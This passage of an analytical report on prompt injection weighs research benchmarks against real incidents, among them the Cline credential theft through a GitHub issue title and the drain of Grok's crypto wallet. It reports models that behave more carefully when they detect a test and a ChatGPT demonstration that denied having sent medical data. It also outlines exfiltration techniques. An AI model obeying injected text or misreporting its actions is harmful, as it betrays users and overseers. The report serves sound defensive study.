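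Such a gain is not necessarily unfair, because a clearer description can help the buyer even when the product has not changed. In 11 of the 16 markets where toolflation stayed mild, buyers were more successful than with the original descriptions, partly because lists of what each tool returned made the tools easier to tell apart. Optimization becomes deception when the new text is false, and injection when the text contains instructions for the assistant.

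**A disclosed advertisement** is not an attack on the assistant, because the assistant can see that the seller paid and can allow for it. In the same study, a "Sponsored" label made a product less likely to be chosen. A product with a 10% chance without the label would have a 7.9% to 8.9% chance with it, depending on the model. The shopper may still have a complaint if the assistant recommends the headphones without mentioning that the shop paid for the placement, because only the assistant reads the page with the label.

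## What does an attack demonstration prove?

A single successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible. When Aim Labs used an email to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, it showed that Microsoft's protections did not rule out such an attack. The demonstration did not show how often the attack would work, whether criminals had used it, or how much damage it had done, each of which needs its own evidence.

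### A ladder of evidence

The evidence on prompt injection forms a ladder of five rungs, and each rung supports a stronger claim about harm than the one below it:

1. Hostile text found in public. Unit 42's scam advertisement, with 24 injection attempts on one page, shows that someone wanted to influence an AI system. It does not show that any assistant read the page, let alone obeyed it.
2. A model obeying such text in a laboratory. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. This shows that the models can follow injected instructions, but the inboxes and shops were simulated, and a finished product may have protections that the test lacked.
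3. A full attack on a live product with default settings. In EchoLeak, the attacker had only to send an email, and the victim only to ask Copilot an ordinary question. This shows that all of the product's protections failed together, at least until Microsoft fixed the flaw.
4. Use against real victims. In 2022, strangers made a recruitment startup's Twitter bot threaten the president. They attacked a working service against its owner's wishes, which no researcher's demonstration does. That was direct injection, though, and it cost the startup only some embarrassment.
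5. Measured loss. An investigator traces a payment, counts stolen records, or shows that customers bought something they would not otherwise have bought. EchoLeak does not qualify, since Microsoft said it affected no customers. The "Summarize with AI" buttons don't qualify either, because Microsoft did not measure whether they changed any purchase. Evidence of loss has to come from incident records, not demonstrations.

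Writers sometimes treat a researcher's demonstration as evidence of real-world attacks. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, count EchoLeak among "in-the-wild attacks", although researchers built it. Chu cites the ShadowPrompt flaw in Claude's browser extension as confirmation that attackers are actively exploiting such weaknesses. But Koi, a security vendor, found and demonstrated the flaw, and its demonstration is not evidence that anyone else used it.

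A lack of reported victims does not show that there are none. A successful attack may leave nothing unusual in the assistant's reply, so a victim may not notice it.

### What does an attack success rate count?

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on what the researchers count as an attempt and as a success. In the competition, participants could try an attack, read the model's response, and submit only the promising attempts for judging. The organizers divided the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts and got a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

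In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. That made success harder, but participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and an expert could do better than the average.

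Many other published rates come from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Lee and colleagues used to study covert attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created four environments: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data, such as an inbox, and tools for reading and changing it. The researchers wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. They then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

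(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues) tests agents in simulated office suite, Slack, travel and banking environments. Each injection sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, in material that the agent has to read for the user's task. When the agent has finished, a program checks the state of the environment, for instance whether money has moved. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. A separate check records whether the agent completed the user's task, which it can do even when the attack succeeds.

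The first results, from 2024, are now outdated, but they show how much the success rate depends on the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time. One travel goal succeeded 0% of the time because it required two actions and the agent often did only one. It had to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. A headline rate is an average over such goals, so choosing easier or harder ones would change it.

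The choice of goals can even change the rate between versions of the same test. According to *SecOPD* (2026), AgentDojo version 1.2.1 has 949 cases. All 320 new ones are in the office suite, raising that suite's share of the total from 38% to 59%. In a recent test of 13 models, the average attack success rate was about 10% in the office suite, 58% in Slack, 43% in travel and 39% in banking. If the new office cases are as hard to attack as the old ones, these figures average out to 32% over the original 629 cases and 25% over the current 949, so a model could seem to have improved by seven points without having changed.

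*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures for the 13 models, also tested whether it matters where the injection enters. The same text was placed in either a tool's output or its description. With the text in the output, GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's goal in 403 cases. With the text in the description, it did so in 18% to 41% of cases, depending on the environment. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for outputs and 6.8% for descriptions. Moving the text reversed the ranking in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, so the test could not establish which model was safer in general. For most models, testing only tool outputs still came close to the higher of the two rates, understating it by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but the gap was large for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

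An attack's success also depends on how the user words the request. In banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AutoDojo* (2026) found an attack success rate of 66.7% when the user let the agent choose the action, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. An agent that has to work out from a document what to do next has more reason to follow instructions in it.

### Repeated tries

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

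1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in 100 independent tries. A low success rate can therefore be serious if the attacker can easily keep trying.

Real tries are not independent, however. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 user tasks, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99. An attacker who faces one of these tasks at random has a 1% chance of success on the first try and still has a 1% chance after 100 tries. Real cases are less extreme, but whenever some are easier than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of at least one success. Published results for Anthropic's models show the effect:

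| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
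| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, and the last two rows are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 tries was 63%, the same as in the worked example, even though its single-try rate was almost five times as high, so every attempt evidently failed in some of the scenarios.

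Attempts can also fail to be independent if the attacker learns from failures and has a better chance on later tries, or if the defender notices the failures and blocks the sender. In the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group did not become noticeably more effective over time.

The formula also matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the trick. If he emails 10,000 people and each email has a 1% chance of working, he can expect about 100 successes whether or not the attempts are independent.

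### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses the same text against every defence. In an adaptive attack, an attacker designs or adjusts the attack with knowledge of the defence it faces. The difference matters because anyone can build a defence that stops one known text, and that defence will look perfect if it is tested only on that text.

Debenedetti and colleagues imitated a simple adaptive attacker by trying four different injections on each case and counting a success if any worked. This raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o by about 10 percentage points over the best single injection. Real adaptive attackers rewrite the text until it works. In the *AutoDojo* tests, a fixed attack never succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro behind a filter, but an adaptive one succeeded 8.2% of the time.

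Naming the model and the user helps an attack only if the names are correct. The AgentDojo attack worked on GPT-4o 45.8% of the time when it referred to them as "the model" and "the user", and 47.7% of the time when it used the right names for both. The rate fell to 23.7% when the attack called the model Claude, and to 23.2% when it used the wrong name for the user. An attacker who is unsure of the names therefore does better to leave them out.

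Attack strength can change a model's score more than a new model generation does. On the benchmark in the table, 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Both results are correct, but a buyer would judge the product very differently depending on which one they saw.

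Even with an adaptive attacker, a success rate may describe either single attacks or whole scenarios. In browser tests that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded with the newest safeguards in place. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

### Starting to obey and finishing the job

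AgentDojo's agents call simulated tools and never navigate a website. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests browser agents by adding injections to VisualWebArena, an existing test environment with working imitations of Reddit and the software-project site GitLab. The attacker can do only what an ordinary user of the site can, such as post a comment or report a problem. There are 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Each goal is tested with two user tasks and two injection formats, which makes 84 cases.

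WASP measures attack success in two ways. The intermediate rate is the share of attacks that divert the agent from the user's task. GPT-4o judges this from the agent's reasoning and actions. The end-to-end rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, such as deleting a project. A program checks this.

In 2025 tests, agents started to obey the attacker in 16% to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates on both measures (85.7% and 16.7%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet started in 50.0% of cases and finished in 3.6%. The researchers followed GPT-4o step by step and described its failures to finish as "security through incompetence". It sometimes returned to the user's task, and it often clicked on something irrelevant while still trying to do what the attacker wanted.

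A low end-to-end attack success rate can mean that a model resists injections or that it is bad at using websites, and only resistance will keep the rate low as models improve. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which helps tell the two apart. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack doesn't show whether it resists injections.

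More recent results suggest that agents have lost some of this accidental protection. *WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 27.0% on WASP across six frontier models. That is higher than any model's overall end-to-end rate in the 2025 tests, but the comparison is uncertain because researchers report both end-to-end and intermediate rates as WASP results. *AgentWatcher* (2026), for instance, gives only the intermediate rate.

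Li and colleagues also found that models often recognize tests. Models asked to classify records of agents' behavior from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP, labelled more than half of the records from each as evaluations. On another benchmark, DoomArena, telling the agent it was being evaluated lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated message of the same length did not lower it. If models are more careful when they detect a test, laboratory rates will understate the risk in real use. The team then built a more realistic set of 50 tasks with adaptive attacks, which succeeded 80.7% of the time against the same six models. These attacks were also harder to resist, so realism does not explain the whole increase.

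Attacks succeed much less often against the best recent models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On the indirect injection benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic release, notes a further improvement.

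Zero vulnerable scenarios out of 129 is a strong result, but it does not establish a rate of zero. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time, since 0.977^129 ≈ 0.05. The true share could therefore plausibly be as high as about 2%, and this estimate applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

### How to read a disclosure

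In August 2026, a month after Anthropic reported that result, Zenity published its attack on Claude in Chrome, which copied a user's inbox. Both can be right. Zenity needed only one attack that worked, and it may have tested a different model or different safeguards. A reader who wants to know what a disclosure like this proves should look for seven details:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
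| Which version of the product and model? | Vendors change both, often without notice. In Anthropic's browser tests, new safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4% with no change of model. |
| Which settings? | The forged click in Claude's extension started a task without the user's approval only in "Act without asking" mode. |
| What did the user have to do? | "Zero-click" attacks on Copilot and Comet still required the user to ask for something. |
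| How many trials were there, and how many failed? | A video shows one success, which may have come after many failures. |
| What happens without the injection? | Some browser assistants moved data between sites with no planted text at all, so a leak alone does not prove that an injection caused it. |
| What did the vendor reply? | A fix confirms that the flaw was real, but not that anyone had used it. A rejection may mean that the attack failed, or only that the vendor considers the behavior intended. |
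| What does the discloser sell? | A security vendor gains from alarming results, and a model's developer gains from reassuring ones. |

A commercial interest is a reason to check the other six answers, but it doesn't justify dismissing the report. Brave competes with Perplexity, yet the attack it demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet browser was specific enough for Perplexity to respond with a fix.

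A control matters most in tests of biased promotion, because the assistant might have recommended the attacker's camera anyway. The tester should ask the same question many times with the injection and many times without it, keeping the rest of the page identical. The order of the products should be shuffled, because shopping agents tend to favor the first offer. The injection's effect is the difference between the two recommendation rates. For the invented cameras that Nestaas and colleagues tested on Bing, the rates were 34.0% and 59.4%, a difference of 25.4 percentage points.

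A handful of questions would not have been enough to detect this. With n independent runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For these rates, ten runs per condition give a margin of error of 42 points, which is larger than the effect. With 100 runs per condition, the margin falls to 13 points and the effect is clear. A screenshot of a single biased answer provides no second condition to compare it with.

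### CVE entries, severity scores and bug bounties

A CVE entry is a numbered public record of a particular flaw in a particular product. This format suited EchoLeak, which depended on specific gaps in Copilot's link filter and its list of approved domains. Microsoft could close those gaps, and customers can see from the entry that it did. But a patch cannot remove a model's general tendency to follow instructions in an email, so that tendency fits the format badly. A year after EchoLeak, SearchLeak got data out of Copilot through a different Microsoft service. The number of CVE entries therefore shows how many routes people have found and recorded, not the number of attacks or the remaining risk.

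Severity scores usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access and user actions the attack requires, and how badly it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet read all the confidential data in one system without an account, but not change anything. Under version 3.1, it scores 7.5 if the victim does not have to do anything and 6.5 if the victim has to click.

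The basic score does not include an attack's success rate. The closest item, attack complexity, can only be low or high, so an injection that works once in 100 tries can get the same score as one that works every time. Biased promotion also scores low because it exposes no data and interrupts no service. If an assessor treated a biased recommendation as a minor loss of integrity and kept the other assumptions, including that the user must act, the score would be 4.3, whether the recommendation concerned headphones or a cancer treatment.

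Bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, set their own rules for which reports qualify. OpenAI turned down Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on Atlas because it lacked a complete attack. Requiring one filters out speculative reports, but it also excludes a missing barrier between websites until someone has written text that exploits it. If a vendor rejects a report, as Perplexity did with CometJacking, the flaw may never get a CVE entry or a severity score, even if the demonstration worked.

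Bounty payments are not a reliable measure of severity, since companies paid from $600 to $7,000 for reports of the same attack, BragJack. A list of paid reports also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it contains only successes. Bounties can still produce useful measurements if a company publishes the failed attempts too. Anthropic lists a live bug bounty among the tests of adaptive attacks in one of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

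## How much harm has been recorded outside demonstrations, and why not more?

People have planted thousands of prompt injections on the public web, but few of these are meant to obtain private data, and investigators have confirmed very few thefts. The clearest measured loss is about $150,000 in cryptocurrency, most of which was later returned.

### What searches of the public web have found

The most detailed field study is the phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website), taken from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also searched the internet-scanning services Censys and Shodan, and found 31,206 matches across the three sources. Because tutorials about prompt injection quote the same phrases, two reviewers checked the matches and confirmed 15,387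 injections.

How common the practice is can be estimated only from the 12,075 injections found in Common Crawl, because the researchers took only pages that already matched from the other two services. These injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and on 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. Injections tend to stay up. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

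The purposes of all 15,387 were as follows (some had more than one):

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
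| – of which: promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

Most prompt injections recorded outside demonstrations are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose bots copy their pages. Nine of the 13 attempts to obtain data targeted the system prompt, and only four targeted other secrets. Promotion was more common, but all 1,040 cases were on just 35 hosts.

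The researchers also tested whether such text works. They took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and gave every page to 13 models in four formats to summarize, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which omits the code showing which passages the author had hidden. Closed commercial models followed the injection in five of 800 trials (0.6%).

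These rates don't measure theft, because the models had no tools or private data, and the sample included requests for random numbers as well as for favorable reviews. Some of the resistance was also accidental. When the models received the complete raw response from the website, about a quarter of the trials ended in an error, mostly because the text was too long.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and businesses promoting themselves, some with elaborate text that seemed to come from automated marketing software. It also found a small number of attempts at data theft. These were crude, and the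 one example it published was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000.

Security vendors have found more determined attackers. The scam page with 24 injections that Unit 42 reported in December 2025 advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve it. Other pages Unit 42 collected contained instructions for agents to donate, buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid plan. Unit 42 describes web injection as "actively weaponized", but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past an AI ad checker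 in real use.

Zscaler, another security vendor, described two campaigns in July 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). One used a fake documentation page for a programming library, with hidden text telling coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license key with cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's test environment, agents running on four of 26 models paid. The other told agents to rank a fake copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, above everything else. Two models judged the fake site legitimate, but none did when they could compare it with the real one.

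No real victim is known to have paid for the license key. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested on the page. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The entry is labeled "AI generated". Anyone who counts incidents from such databases may be counting attempts as losses.

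### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found bluntly told the model to drop its task and do something else. They mostly searched for commands of this kind, which partly explains why the injections they found were crude. Their search might have missed text like EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI. They also did not search images, and they describe their total as a lower bound.

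A web archive also contains only what its crawler can reach. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and it has no access to email or private documents. A website can also show an injection to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler.

These gaps matter more for data theft than for promotion. A shop that wants recommendations will put its text on a public page, but a thief who wants someone's email will do better to send that person a message, because an assistant that reads the message already has access to the mailbox. The count of 13 is very weak evidence of how often thieves use such messages.

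Attackers use prompt injection outside demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that in October 2026 the security vendor Barracuda described phishing emails containing a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent in a summary. Barracuda did not say how many such emails it had seen.

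A bank transfer can carry a prompt injection. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a demonstration by their security company, Blue41, at a digital bank with over 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a customer account with instructions in the payment description, where no web crawler would see them. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and produced a personalized phishing message.

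### The Alibaba Cloud case

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud turned out to be sending prompt injections to its own customers' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a Chinese developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro, had an AI agent manage his account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, ordinary queries began to fail, and some of the replies contained a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to the agent.

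The text was written as if it came from an "analysis proxy" that needed information about the client. It contained instructions for the agent to send the computer's login name, the email address the developer used for his code, his public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools. The developer's queries required none of this information, and he did not supply it.

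IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入* reports that he then repeated the requests with two other programs to check whether someone had tampered with his computer or connection. He got the strange reply whenever a request carried the official tool's exact identifying text, and ordinary errors when he altered that text slightly. The connection had a valid Alibaba certificate. This suggests that the reply came from Alibaba's own servers, although all the tests came from one person's machine and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

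Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice on 2 December. It said frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a security measure, and that it had wanted the details to tell malicious automation from normal use. It promised that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of abuse and would stop sending such measures as prompts. Frequent calls do not explain why a single request was enough to produce the text. Alibaba has not said whether any agent sent it data.

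Alibaba's stated motive resembles that of the website owners who try to expose AI bots, but Alibaba asked for much more in its text. The case also shows the limits of trusting a plugin because of who made it. The developer had installed the genuine tool, and the certificate correctly showed where the reply came from, but not whether the agent should follow the reply's instructions.

### Confirmed attacks

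Two attacks in 2026 went beyond planted text and had real victims. The first affected Cline, an AI coding tool. In December 2025 its developers had set up an AI agent on GitHub to sort incoming problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how a stranger could use this agent to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline:

1. The attacker files a problem report with instructions in its title.
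2. The agent reads the title and follows them.
3. This lets the attacker tamper with a cache, a store of reusable files. The agent's job shared this cache with the job that builds Cline's nightly releases.
4. The release job loads the tampered files, which steal its publishing credentials.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, after getting no response from Cline. On 17 February an unknown attacker used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the credential theft to an injection in the title of a GitHub problem report.

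LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of compromised machines may be lower than the title states, because one machine can download a package several times. Willison pointed out that the attacker could have distributed something much worse than OpenClaw to the same people.

The second attack took cryptocurrency through Bankrbot, an automated service that carries out transactions for users of the social network X on orders they give in their posts. Bankrbot creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Whoever controls an account controls its wallet, so Bankrbot could treat a post by Grok as an order to spend. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that a membership token in Grok's wallet had expanded what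 the wallet could do. In May 2026 the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code, which led the two systems to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankrbot's founder said about 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute. If the tokens were worth $150,000, the remaining loss is about $30,000. The victim was also unusual, because nobody at xAI managed the wallet.

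The table places the main real-world cases on the ladder of evidence, which runs from hostile text found in public (rung 1) to measured loss (rung 5).

| Case | Rung | What public reports establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails, October 2026 | 1 | Attackers add injections to ordinary phishing | Whether any assistant obeyed |
| Fake documentation page, July 2026 | 1 (2 in Zscaler's test) | Four of 26 models paid in a test | Whether any real agent paid |
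| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | 1 | The company's servers asked agents for data | Whether any agent sent it |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, February 2026 | 1 | 31 companies tried to influence assistants' memories | Whether any recommendation changed |
| Cline, February 2026 | 4 | A stolen credential and about 4,000 downloads | What the downloads cost anyone |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | 5 | At least $150,000 in tokens taken, mostly recovered | The final loss |

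Neither of the two attacks with real victims went through a browser assistant or a plugin connected to a mailbox. No confirmed theft by criminals through either route appears to have become public by early December 2026. Evidence of harm from biased promotion is even scarcer, since nobody has traced a purchase to an injection.

### Why the record is so short

**Many things have to go right for the thief.** Suppose a thief emails a million strangers, hoping their assistants will send back something valuable. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the conditions above it hold.

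| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The recipient has an assistant that can read the mailbox | 20% |
| The email gets past the spam filter | 30% |
| The assistant retrieves the email for some request | 25% |
| The model follows the instructions | 2% |
| The assistant has a working outgoing channel | 20% |
| The criminal can make money from the data | 10% |

The chance that one email succeeds is the product of all six:

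0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.000006

The criminal can therefore expect six victims from a million emails. A researcher who demonstrates the same attack sets up an account with a connected mailbox, puts a secret in the mailbox and asks the assistant to read the email. This setup guarantees most of the conditions the attack needs, and the researcher can retry until the model complies. An attack can therefore work in demonstrations and still have few recorded victims.

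The number of victims could rise quickly, since doubling any three of the six probabilities would multiply it by eight. The first probability may already be too low. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. With 36% in the first row, the million emails would produce about 11 victims.

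The explanation also applies only to attacks on strangers. For an attacker who knows that a particular executive uses a particular assistant, several of the conditions in the table are already met. Cline is an open-source project developed publicly on GitHub, which made it easier for an attacker to see that the conditions were met.

**Criminals have easier options.** *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an unskilled attacker who used AI coding agents to break into companies. The attacker directed the agents personally and did not need to hijack anyone else's. Phishing also still works on people, and the criminals behind the fake documentation page that Zscaler reported tried to cheat human developers too.

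Google makes a similar argument about costs and benefits. It says injection used to be exotic and hijacked assistants often failed to carry out the attacker's orders, but it expects more attacks as assistants become more capable and criminals automate their work. There are signs of a market for injection tools. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the security vendor Proofpoint, describes criminals advertising them on closed forums, and Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, but an attacker who already sends phishing emails can add hidden text to them for almost nothing.

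**Vendors fix what researchers report**, though often slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, a flaw that the security company Radware reported to OpenAI in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed in mid-December. ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, an earlier Radware discovery. That fix had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so the new attack supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit.

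Microsoft took longer to fix CoSnitch, a set of flaws in its consumer Copilot. Researchers reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026, according to The Hacker News. A flaw in Grok let a web page with encrypted instructions extract users' chats. Its discoverer reported it in June, and the attack still worked in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

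Patching can't be the main reason so little harm has been recorded if flaws stay open for months. CoSnitch was open for at least eight months, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Secrecy may have helped more than the patch did, because criminals can't copy a method they haven't heard of. Cline's case fits this explanation only loosely. The altered release came eight days after Khan's article, but Khan wrote that the vulnerable setup was already gone, so the attacker may have stolen the credential before the article appeared.

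**Models resist crude text.** The results from Khodayari and colleagues support this, as do the 22 models that did not pay in Zscaler's test. This resistance explains why today's web pages do little damage, but a skilled attacker could get past it. In the TechRadar report, researchers from Salt Labs sent a plain hidden instruction to Manus, an AI agent connected to a Gmail account. Manus recognized it as malicious and warned the user. When the researchers disguised a harmless piece of code with a rarely used encoding, Manus ran it before giving any warning. Manus's developer has fixed that flaw.

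**Victims may not notice.** In one of Check Point's demonstrations, the user pasted a prompt that secretly made ChatGPT send out details from a medical document. When the researchers asked whether it had sent the information to anyone, ChatGPT said it had not, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and nobody knows whether criminals had used it.

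An employer's security team may see no more than the user does. In the ShadowLeak attack, the data left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the employer's network. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in which Copilot kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server, so an investigator could not tell from the first prompt alone what the attacker had taken.

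The small number of reports is fairly good evidence that payment theft is rare, because people notice missing money. It is weaker evidence about data theft, because copying an email leaves the original in place and the victim may never connect a later fraud with the assistant. It is almost no evidence about biased promotion, because a shopper whose assistant steers them to the wrong headphones will almost never find out why.

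### A manageable risk, or luck?

One argument that the risk is manageable is that attackers have had time to exploit it. ChatGPT plugins appeared in March 2023, and researchers have published working attacks ever since. Criminals adopt profitable methods quickly, yet Google, which has a strong incentive to look for attacks on its products, found almost no serious attempts at theft on the public web. The known losses are also tiny compared with those from ordinary online fraud.

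The two confirmed attacks also depended on unnecessary permissions. Cline's report-sorting agent shared a cache with the release process, and a chatbot's public posts could control a wallet. A company that avoids such mistakes, fixes reported flaws and asks for approval before payments may reasonably accept the remaining risk, as banks accept some card fraud. Refusing to use assistants at all would also have drawbacks.

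Rehberger, who demonstrated many of the early attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot, thinks companies are drawing the wrong conclusion from how little harm has been recorded. Willison (2025) discusses his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how organizations ignore a safety rule, get away with it and gradually come to treat the violation as normal. Her best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

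Rehberger sees the same process in AI. A language model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads, but companies let that output trigger more and more actions without human approval because nothing went wrong the last time. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

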